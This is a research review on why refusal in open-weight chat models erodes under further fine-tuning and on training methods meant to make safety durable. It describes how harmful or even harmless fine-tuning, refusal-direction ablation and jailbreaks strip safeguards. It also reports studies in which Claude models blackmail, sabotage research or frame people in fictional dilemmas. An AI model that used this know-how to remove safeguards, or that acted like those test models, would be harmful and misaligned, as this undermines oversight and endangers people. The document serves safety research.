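Further training can remove much of a chat model's refusal, even when the data contains nothing harmful. Researchers reported this in 2023, and Qi and colleagues saw it in 2024 after training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues. Newer open models behave the same way. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two of them on ordinary instructions, then measured harmful answers on HEx-PHI and general knowledge on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions.

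| Model | Later harmless training | Harmful answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | A little | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Much more | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | A little | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Much more | 57.9% | 50.6% |

The models lost knowledge more slowly than they lost refusal, but they did lose some. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the small amount of training removed about 31% of Llama's advantage over that score and about 9% of Qwen's. With much more training, Llama scored little better than guessing, although its rate of harmful answers rose no further.

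Harmless training weakens safety in some cases but not in others. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful training did. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that training on code caused heavy forgetting in mathematics and other tasks but did not affect safety. The type of update also matters. When Guo and colleagues allowed only low-rank changes to the weights, Llama gave 2.4% harmful answers and scored 68.2% on MMLU after a little training, but more training still raised harmful answers to 44.8%.

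### Small updates and sensitive directions

The amount of safety training is a poor guide to how long refusal lasts, though more of it should help if refusal is fragile because safety training changes the weights so little. Guo and colleagues gave both models either a little or a lot of extra safety training, after which none of the resulting versions gave harmful answers. They then trained each version on one of two harmless datasets. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the version with a little extra safety training ended up more harmful than the released model, by 4 to 10 percentage points. A lot of extra safety training made the model less harmful in three of the four, by 2 to 16 points.

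Another explanation is that refusal depends on few weights or directions, so damage to a small part of the network can disable it. But an update for an unrelated task should mostly miss such a small target in a space with billions of dimensions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proposes that the first steps of harmless training may avoid the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path towards them. Under the paper's conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies that loss by 16. Growth this fast can't continue indefinitely, and when Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of the two released models, harmful answers were no more common after much more training than after a little. In some other settings, harmful answers kept becoming more common, as they did with low-rank updates.

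Guo and colleagues looked for the sensitive directions in real models. With g for the gradient of log p(refusal) with respect to a block of weights, they measured the block's *sharpness*, its sensitivity in the most sensitive direction v:

sharpness = max over ‖v‖ = 1 of the average of (v·g)²

In the baseline model, the leading direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for answers to science questions. Safety training cut the sharpness for refusals roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Later harmless training raised that sharpness again near the output. In the last layer, it rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for the science answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training disrupts a narrow route from harmfulness to refusal in the last MLPs.

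The rise in sharpness could just as well be a result of losing refusal as a cause of it. A token's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If a refusal token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.9 for any reason, the gradient becomes about ten times larger and the sharpness about a hundred times larger. The science answers stayed more probable, so their sharpness would change less.

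Some researchers blame conflict between the new task and safety, in which a few harmless examples push the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones would. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama only on the harmless examples with the least conflict. When they ranked the examples by one method, the share of harmful answers fell from 63–83% to 53–55%. Conflict seems to make the damage worse, but most of it occurs without conflict.

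### Losing refusal without losing recognition

Safety training usually doesn't remove the knowledge a model needs to give harmful answers, as Olmo's scores with refusal disabled suggest. This explains why a model can give detailed harmful answers as soon as it stops refusing, but not why it stops.

The model may also still recognise that the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions and found that this barely changed the internal signal for harmfulness. Their detector, which reads that signal, kept working. A test that only counts refusals can't distinguish such a model from one that no longer represents harm.

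Guo and colleagues also found a partly intact refusal signal. After Llama was trained on harmless data, the scores of refusal words still rose through its middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the last layer's activation from the safety-trained model into this further-trained model restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the last layer causes the failure. However, only the final conversion into word scores comes after that layer, so copying its output should restore nearly everything, wherever the failure began. Testing how early in the network a copied activation starts to help would be more informative.

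Refusal is also easy to bring back. Training on a few safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0% in both models. Without any training, starting Llama's reply with a refusal phrase reduced harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with a little extra safety training and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with a lot. This drop is weak evidence that anything from safety training survived, because base models also tend to decline once a reply starts with a refusal. The recovery from a few examples is better evidence, but it lacks a comparison with a model that had never had safety training, which might learn to refuse from the same examples almost as fast.

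### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that safety training is fragile because it uses far less data than pretraining. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour *elasticity*, and derive it by treating the model as a data compressor.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because an efficient code gives short descriptions to likely tokens. The number of bits needed for a text x is:

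code length = −Σ log₂ p(xₖ | earlier tokens)

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict several datasets therefore amounts to finding one code for all of them. A model of limited size can't fit everything, and a given improvement saves more bits on a large dataset than on a small one.

Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a much smaller one D₂ (alignment) and a still smaller disturbance D₃ (later fine-tuning). Their main theorem states that as D₃ grows, compression gets worse on both D₁ and D₂, but at very different rates:

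rate of worsening on D₂ ≈ k × rate of worsening on D₁, with k = |D₁| / |D₂|

The relation holds up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, a disturbance that barely changes the model's fit to the pretraining data could change its fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. Dataset size corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in the model's KL divergence from the dataset corresponds to how far the spring stretches. The product of the two is about the same for every dataset.

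The theorem assumes that probability over the possible responses follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses have most of the probability. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the theory's main limitation. Differences in dataset size alone are not enough to produce the factor k. If the three datasets have no responses in common and a model fits their mixture perfectly, adding D₃ dilutes D₁ and D₂ by the same proportion, so the number of bits needed to encode each of their responses rises by the same amount.

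A larger gap is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Real fine-tuning comes last and usually includes no pretraining text, so nothing in the loss rewards a return to pretrained behavior. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real models are elastic.

### Testing for resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues first tested whether it is easier to move a model back towards pretraining than away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama base models in three equal stages, saved a checkpoint after each stage, and collected each checkpoint's responses to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones, and later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones. Moving back towards pretraining gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across general instructions, truthful answers and safe replies.

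For safe replies, the gaps ranged from 0.0007 to 0.043 on losses of 0.2 to 0.3, so some were tiny. The later checkpoint was also trained from the earlier one, which could make going back easier even without a pull from pretraining. The two sets of responses may also differ in how predictable they are, which would affect the loss directly.

In their second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on different amounts of positive data, either favourable film reviews or safe replies, and then on small amounts of the opposite. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but lost them faster and ended up worse than models with less. The decline then slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast fall to a pull towards the pretrained state, and the slowdown to the model being nearly back in that state.

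Part of this would happen even without such a pull, because unsafe examples change the model most while it still assigns unsafe replies a low probability. This explains the fast fall and the slowdown, but not why the better-trained models ended up worse.

The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models, and in TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion. These trends are the most direct support for elasticity, since under the theory more pretraining data should strengthen the pull. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the same account to individual training examples.

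Elasticity explains the harmless-training results less well. Ordinary instruction data disturbs the model, but it also teaches the model to answer what it is asked, which could weaken refusal without moving the model any closer to its pretrained state.

### Why formulaic refusals may fade faster

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound that doesn't involve the pretraining data at all. Let S be the probability that a model gives a safe reply. In the simplest case, with a single prompt and one-token replies, a small training step changes S in proportion to:

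S(1 − S) × [(a − b)·p − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ²]

Here a contains the probability of each safe reply, given that the reply is safe, b contains the same for unsafe replies, and p describes the new training data. The term with p is the effect of the new data's content. The other two terms are the rebound, which works against whichever kind of reply currently dominates. The rebound is stronger when that kind of reply is concentrated on a few tokens, because the sum of the squared probabilities is then larger.

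Suppose S is 0.9, the unsafe replies are spread evenly over ten first tokens, and the new data favours neither kind of reply, so the first term is zero. If every refusal starts with the same token, the bracket is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If refusals are also spread evenly over ten first tokens, it is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The formulaic refusals therefore fade about 11 times as fast. Real chat models are close to the formulaic case because they open their refusals with set phrases.

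To test this, Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B safety training with four levels of variety, from a fixed template to replies in many styles. At equal safety rates, the models with narrower training lost their safety faster, whether the later training data was unsafe or consisted of ordinary instructions. This may also explain why a little extra safety training made refusal more fragile in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, if that training made the models' refusals more uniform.

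The rebound works in both directions. Models that Huang and colleagues had trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps on good data. Quick reversal is also not specific to safety, since models trained to write positive or negative film reviews reverted just as readily when trained on the opposite kind. The formula assumes short supervised training in which the influence of one example on another stays roughly stable. Its quantities are too large to measure in a real model, so the experiments test its predictions only indirectly.

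### Traces of earlier training

Further training can reverse a model's behaviour without erasing all the effects of earlier training. Huang and colleagues trained models towards one behaviour, trained them back until their behaviour matched the starting model's, and then repeated the original training. Models that had trained longer the first time relearned the behaviour faster. This held for safe replies, misbehaviour and film reviews.

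The reversed models also gave higher probabilities to the text from the first stage than the starting model did. In one Gemma-2-2B run, the average log-probability per token of the safe replies was −1.38 in the starting model and −1.04 after long safety training and its reversal. The typical token probability therefore rose from about 25% to 35%, with no visible difference in safety. The trend was similar in the other runs, though noisier for misbehaviour. As Huang and colleagues point out, a pull towards pretraining doesn't by itself explain why the traces depend on the length of the first stage.

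In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked the opposite question, whether safety training erases earlier harmful training. They trained two copies of the Qwen1.5 base model at each of three sizes. One copy received only safety training, and the other received harmful training first and then the same safety training. Both copies then refused nearly all of 320 requests, giving harmful answers to at most 0.4% on average. The researchers next gave both copies the same new harmful training, in five increasing amounts. They ran the whole experiment three times for each size.

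Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models before this last stage. They used a *Jacobian lens*, a relative of the logit lens that estimates how an activation in a middle layer would affect the final word scores. They listed the 20 highest-scoring words at four points in each reply and had a language model count those that named a harmful goal or a means to it. For example, "phishing" would count if it appeared in the list while the model was refusing to help with phishing.

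| Model size | Extra rise in harmful answers, smallest amount | Extra rise, largest amount | Extra harmful words per list of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.7 points | 2.7 points | 0.07 |
| 4B | 12.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.11 |
| 7B | 4.1 points | 5.7 points | 0.07 |

Each figure is the result for the copy with earlier harmful training minus the result for the copy without it. The effect on behaviour is clearest in the 4B model. After the smallest amount of new training, the copy with earlier exposure gave harmful answers 44.8% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the other copy. There was no gap at the two largest amounts. In the 7B model, the 4.1-point gap is smaller than the standard deviations across runs, which were 7 to 8 points.

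The internal differences are also small, about one extra harmful word in every 10 to 15 lists. They were positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and type of harm. The exceptions were physical harm in the 0.5B model, and cyber abuse and identity-based abuse in the 7B model. The size of the differences also depended on the method of reading the activations. With the ordinary logit lens, one run at each size showed no difference in the 0.5B model (−0.006) and smaller differences in the other two models (0.052 and 0.035).

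The copy with the earlier exposure was trained for longer, and no third copy received the same amount of harmless training, so some of the effect may come from the extra training itself. The new harmful training also seems to reuse examples from the earlier exposure, so faster relearning could reflect memory of those texts more than a general readiness to do harm. Yang and colleagues describe a test of whether the internal differences predict the later rise in harmful answers, but report no result for it.

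Even with these limits, both studies show that models with the same refusal rate can differ in ways that affect what they learn next. Lu and colleagues found something similar in models that differed only in the last part of pretraining. These models refused about equally often after SFT but at different rates after DPO.

### Whether other trained skills are as fragile

Refusal may be easy to undo because anything a model learns in a short stretch of fine-tuning is easy to undo. To rule this out, researchers need to compare how much a model's refusal and its other skills from post-training weaken under the same further training.

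Guo and colleagues made such a comparison. They trained the two models on either science questions or news stories, then gave them the same small amount of harmless training that had destroyed refusal:

| Skill and model | Released model | After skill training | After harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Science, Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News, Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
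| News, Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

The scores fell by 1.5 to 13.5 points, while harmful answers rose by 60 to 86 points in the models with extra safety training. Refusal was clearly more fragile than these skills. But the skill training had added little in most of the models, and it had lowered Llama's science score. In three of the four rows, the later training removed more than the skill training had added. The exception was the Qwen news model, which gained 7.3 points and then lost about a fifth of that gain.

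Knowledge is also an awkward comparison for refusal because each fact has to be recalled separately, so damage to one need not affect the rest. Refusals all depend on the same choice between a few opening words. If refusal words score 1 to 3 points higher than compliance words on every harmful request, a general shift of 3 points towards compliance reverses nearly all the refusals. A fairer comparison would be another habit that depends on a shared choice, such as always replying in a certain format.

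Such habits can be very fragile. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on nutrition questions, and the share of unrelated queries that the model acknowledged were not about food fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. The model's score for harder instruction following fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. The first drop is as large as any loss of refusal in the tests by Guo and colleagues, though the nutrition training differed from theirs and probably taught the model to treat every query as a food question.

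In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) gave seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 80 billion parameters the same legal or medical training and tracked many kinds of behaviour. Other abilities declined more than knowledge did. In an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model with legal training, scores rose by 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on instruction following, but fell by 16.4% on tasks in other languages. Robustness and default behaviour drifted markedly across the models. The study also tests refusal of harmful requests, but groups it with willingness to answer harmless and incomplete requests, so its category averages do not isolate refusal.

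How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised training for a similar gain on the new task. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's use of answers the model generates as it learns. Their measure of forgetting was an average that included two safety tests. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that even supervised training causes far less forgetting than people think if developers tune it to retain old skills. Most of the evidence that refusal is fragile comes from supervised training, so it may exaggerate how fragile refusal is under other methods.

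These comparisons show that refusal is more fragile than knowledge. They don't establish whether it is also more fragile than other habits learned in post-training, because none of them measures how quickly refusal and another equally strong habit disappear under the same training.

### From "easy to undo" to "thin"

The missing comparison matters because easy reversal is evidence that safety training is thin only if deeper changes would be harder to reverse. If, for example, a little further training undid 95% of thin behaviours and 20% of deep ones, seeing refusal disappear would multiply the odds that it was thin rather than deep by almost five. If the same training undid 80% of deep behaviours, the odds would rise by a factor of only about 1.2. The results on film reviews and nutrition suggest that fine-tuned behaviour is often easy to reverse, but no one knows how deep those behaviours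 were either.

Training that removes refusal can also be easy to reverse. A few safety examples can restore refusal after harmless training, and a few steps on good data can reverse training in misbehaviour. If easy reversal meant that a change was shallow, the training that removes refusal would be shallow too. That may well be true, since a model can stop refusing and still register harm, give higher probabilities to its old refusals and relearn them quickly. But then most of what safety training built could still be there, so the loss of refusal is weak evidence of how much it built.

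## Training methods meant to make safety harder to remove

Further training can quickly remove refusal, but it usually leaves the knowledge required for harmful answers intact. Developers can respond by making refusal harder to remove, or by making sure the model has little dangerous knowledge left if refusal is removed.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge already in the weights, but mostly hides it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with documents related to biological threats and some without.

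The filter first searches for terms from a list that a language model compiled from relevant papers. About 92% of pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need another check. A small classifier can then sort the rest into documents to keep and documents to remove, using less than 1% as much computation as training. For the main pretraining run, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. For one version of the model, they used the classifier to keep some flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens.

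O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with the biology questions from *The WMDP Benchmark*. Always choosing the longest answer to these questions scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second test, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

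The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards could.

Further training on unrelated text is a more informative test of what the models contained. Training on Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breakers ineffective but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This text could hardly have taught the biology answers, so the models with circuit breakers must still have contained them, while the filtered models apparently had little such knowledge to recover.

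O'Brien and colleagues note that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms, and that good text on dangerous subjects may be harder to obtain than computing power. Their models were also fairly weak. The team chose the length of training so that the unfiltered model would reach 50% on the original biology test. A stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from related ones.

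Adding false information did not improve on filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed in rewritten papers full of errors, the models' scores often rose. They suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better.

Filtering also removes knowledge that has legitimate uses. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an alternative that confines such knowledge to modules that can be switched on or off. Deleting those modules before releasing a model should have much the same effect as filtering, if the knowledge has not also formed elsewhere in the network.

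### Missing knowledge and willingness to help

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and included the passage containing the answer with each question. The filtered models answered well while models with circuit breakers did not, so the two methods complement each other. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood attacks that used both further training and supplied text.

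This weakness could be useful when a filtered model stays on a company's servers. The company could give the model access to a restricted database only when it serves trusted users.

Filtering also doesn't teach a model to refuse. The models in the study had no chat or safety training, so the tests measured only their knowledge. Such a model might agree to give dangerous instructions and then get them all wrong. A test that counts refusals would rate it as unsafe even though a knowledge test would rate it as safe.

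O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of documents. A willingness to help with harm doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model could pick it up from many kinds of text. If they are right, filtering cannot replace refusal training, and developers who want refusal to last have to change what the model learns about harmful requests.

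### Adding safety material to pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote harmful web text instead of only removing it. They scored text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They rewrote passages scored 1 to 3 to explain the context and the risks. They turned passages scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and then into articles about why the request was wrong. They also scattered a special warning token through unsafe passages.

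They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material, then gave them all nearly the same instruction and safety tuning. At that point, attacks almost never succeeded against any of them. Differences appeared after further training on school mathematics:

| Pretraining text | Successful attacks after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
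| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral explanations | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tokens | about 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly less safe. Sam and colleagues also found that a base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of those they compared. Neither result contradicts *Deep Ignorance*, because these tests measure whether a model complies with a request, which it can do without expert knowledge.

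The result in the last row of the table may partly reflect how the model generates text. Maini and colleagues designed the warning token for use with a search that looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token. Someone who has downloaded the weights can generate text without this search, so it would not restrain them.

When Maini and colleagues introduced the warning token only during instruction tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the mathematics training. They conclude that safety has to be part of pretraining. But pretraining also gave the model far more examples of the token than instruction tuning did, so the amount of training could matter as much as the timing. The same is true of the refusals and moral explanations.

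Safety pretraining seems to do little harm to a model's usefulness. The safety-pretrained models did about as well as the others on standard benchmarks and did not refuse more harmless requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a later study, found that adding synthetic text about alignment to pretraining had only a marginal effect on general capabilities, and reports that the benefits complement those of post-training.

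A model that stays safe after harmless training may still become unsafe after harmful training. When O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one of Maini and colleagues' filtered models, the variants did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models did.

### Tying the recognition of harm to refusal

Many jailbreaks succeed because a model registers harm without refusing, or refuses too weakly. *HARC* tries to close this gap in models that already have safety training. The method measures how well the activation at the end of a request lines up with the harmfulness direction, and how well the activation after the template's closing markers lines up with the refusal direction. With p(harm) and p(refuse) for these two cosine similarities, the training loss is:

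loss on harmful requests = max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refuse))

loss on harmless requests = max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(refuse))

The margin m was 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose a jailbreak has a p(harm) of 0.6 and a p(refuse) of 0.1. The harmfulness term is already zero, so the whole loss of 0.4 comes from the refusal term, and training strengthens refusal.

A similar loss applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, because a model's activations often reflect harm while it writes an answer, even if the prompt hid that harm. Two more loss terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's.

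The table compares this method with ordinary supervised training on the same examples. A judge rated the replies to four kinds of jailbreak, and the ratings are rescaled so that 0 is harmless and 1 is fully harmful.

| Model and training | Harmfulness under jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 0.430 | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 0.157 | 23.9% |
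| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 0.133 | 2.6% |

General abilities hardly changed. Much of the improvement on harmless requests came from keeping predictions close to the original model's, which by itself cut refusals from 23.9% to 6.5% in Llama and from 33.9% to 9.6% in Qwen. The loss terms for the two directions mainly helped against jailbreaks. On three of the four kinds of jailbreak, adding them lowered average harmfulness from 0.233 to 0.120 in Llama and from 0.400 to 0.173 in Qwen.

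The method worked poorly on harmful requests disguised as computer code, where harmfulness fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama. In the original model, these prompts registered on neither direction, so the training had little to strengthen. *HARC* acknowledges that the method amplifies existing recognition of harm rather than creating it. The method therefore depends on earlier training, much as ordinary safety tuning seems to.

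The loss strengthens the harmfulness and refusal directions separately. Nothing in it connects them, although the method is described as "coupling" them, so a model could satisfy it with two detectors that never interact. After training, the two directions were more similar in the trained layers and those after them, and two kinds of jailbreak prompt had moved close to plainly harmful requests. But the training targeted these same directions. Adding only the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, before and after training, would better test whether recognising harm now leads to refusal.

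The change did not make refusal harder to remove. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned the model to its original behaviour, and ordinary supervised training failed after about the same number. Circuit breakers remained partly effective until about 400 examples. *HARC* attributes its method's weakness to changing only a small part of the activation space, which leaves an attacker little to undo. That explanation is incomplete, because ordinary supervised training has no such restriction and failed just as quickly.

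### Varying the first words of refusals

Refusal is easy to ablate if most of its signal lies along one direction. Labunets attributes this concentration partly to the formulaic openings of refusals in training data. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes the model's final activations in a similar direction.

The argument starts from a matrix with one row per training example and one column per word in the vocabulary, with a 1 wherever that word opens that example's refusal. Its stable rank depends only on the most common opening:

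stable rank = number of examples / number that share the most common first word

If 60 of 80 refusals start with "I", the stable rank is about 1.3. If 16 different first words appear equally often, the stable rank is 16. The gradient that reaches the last layer also depends on what the model already predicts, so its stable rank rises much less as first words become more varied, and it soon levels off. In the experiment on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the gradient's stable rank roughly doubled as it propagated back from the last layer to the middle layers, where refusal is easiest to ablate.

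Labunets tested whether varying how refusals begin makes refusal harder to remove. The model was trained to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with between 1 and 16 different openings for its refusals. Training for each version stopped at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. In versions trained on more openings, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed less of the refusal.

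Timing could explain part of the difference, because the versions took different numbers of steps to reach 60% and the effect of ablation changes quickly during this kind of training. The starting model had also already learned ordinary refusals. The test ablated only one direction, and a signal spread over three may still be removable by ablating all three. Labunets thinks variety alone is unlikely to be a complete defence.

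Varied safety replies may help against further training as well as ablation. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, they slowed the loss of safety under further training. Varied openings take little effort to write, but no one has tested whether one set of refusals improves resistance to both ablation and further training.

### Restricting safety training to one circuit

Yu and colleagues restricted safety training to the base model's refusal circuit, hoping to change refusal without disturbing other abilities. As a control, they updated the same number of randomly chosen rows instead. Averaged over four random seeds, harmful answers on HarmBench were less common after training the circuit than after training random rows in Llama (5.5% against 20.3%), Qwen (11.3% against 19.8%) and Mistral (5.4% against 12.6%).

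Other prompts show a cost. Yu and colleagues also used XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process, and harmful ones with similar wording. These are the results after supervised training:

| Model | Similar harmful prompts answered: before training | Ordinary training | Circuit only | Harmless prompts refused: ordinary training | Circuit only | Random rows |
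|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 50.5% | 62.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.5% | 30.5% | 47.5% | 28.4% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.0% | 40.0% | 51.0% | 7.6% | 5.6% | 5.2% |

After circuit training, Llama refused few harmless prompts, but it still answered nearly as many of the similar harmful prompts as before. It had learned to refuse the standard harmful requests in HarmBench, but its behavior hardly changed on less obviously harmful requests. Ordinary training had a broader effect, and it led to more mistakes in both models where the two methods produced very different rates of refusal on harmless prompts.

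Training random rows kept refusals of harmless prompts about as low as training the circuit did. The low refusal rate therefore seems to come mostly from changing few rows, while the choice of rows helps explain why the model refuses more of the standard harmful requests. With DPO, circuit training did slightly better than ordinary training on the similar harmful prompts in Llama and Mistral. In Qwen, ordinary DPO cut the rate of harmful answers to these prompts to 1%, compared with 36% for circuit training. But the model then refused 34.8% of the harmless prompts, about twice as many as after circuit training.

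Circuit training is narrower, and on some models more precise, but it does not make safety harder to remove. Its restriction on which weights can change applies only while the developer trains the model, and anyone who trains the model afterwards can change every weight. Yu and colleagues did not test whether their models kept refusing after later training. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, even freezing the weights that matter most for refusal mostly failed to protect it.

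### Training against later modification

Tamper-resistant training makes durability itself the objective. In the method that Tamirisa and others introduced in 2024, known as TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and then adjusts the original weights so that the model would still be safe afterwards. With W for the weights and Δ(W) for the change the simulated attacker would make, the goal is roughly:

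minimise over W: safety loss at W + Δ(W), plus ordinary loss at W

Latent adversarial training has the same structure, but its simulated attacker changes activations instead of weights. Simulating many steps of fine-tuning takes more compute, and the result depends on which attacks the developer simulates. The model might learn to resist those attacks, for example by making their first steps ineffective, while keeping the ability that the attacker wants to recover.

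The early results did not hold up well in later tests. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was compute-intensive and delicate, and because two later evaluations had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Reviewing the field, they found that earlier tamper-resistance methods typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training.

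These methods also protect against only some kinds of modification. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that current safeguards leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in place, and that interventions requiring no training can still access it. The paper's own method incorporates refusal ablation into the safety training objective and makes both ablation and fine-tuning attacks less successful.

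That approach may produce a deeper change, or only resistance to the interventions the developer thought of. Latent adversarial training is a reason for caution, because it made refusal activations more concentrated in experiments by Abbas and colleagues. *TamperBench* (2026) tests safeguards more broadly by combining several kinds of fine-tuning with interventions on activations. It points out that developers often evaluate safety only on the original model, which can make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

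### Teaching reasons instead of similar examples

All these methods start from a known kind of harmful request or modification. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether alignment training carries over to situations that look nothing like the training examples. They tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI working on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Refusing a user's request is a different problem, but it also depends on how far training generalizes.

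Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the test cases. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's replies in the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for its choices, the rate fell to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These look very different from the test, because the assistant never has to choose for itself and uses no tools. Three million tokens of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the closely matched dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate went back up to 19%.

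The advice data also gave the best result on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the matched dilemmas had improved results on the original test but hardly improved them on such audits. A developer who ran only the original test could therefore wrongly conclude that this training had reduced misbehaviour in general.

Training on text without conversations can also help. Before teaching a base model to chat, Kutasov and colleagues trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that training was not meant to undo it.

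They attribute the original misbehaviour to gaps in safety training. They argue that in situations the training did not cover, the model falls back on what pretraining suggests an AI in such a story would do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI in the story another name, which supports this explanation. Its good behaviour depended partly on the AI's name, which has no moral relevance, as one might expect if training had tied that behaviour to a particular character.

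### Deeper changes and better scores

*Teaching Claude Why* provides the best evidence of broad generalisation, but that evidence is behavioural. A model that behaves well in unfamiliar situations may have learned general principles or a strong habit of acting like one well-behaved character, and later training might remove one more easily than the other. The results from *Safety Pretraining*, also behavioural, show that refusal survives some harmless training. They don't show whether this is because the model represents harm differently, links harm to refusal more strongly, or has had more practice at refusing.

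*HARC* measured its method's effect on activations, but the resulting refusals disappeared as quickly as those from ordinary supervised training. A measured internal change is therefore not enough to show that refusals will be hard to remove. Labunets measured both an internal property and resistance to removal in the same experiment, which links the two more closely, but only for one small model and one kind of intervention.

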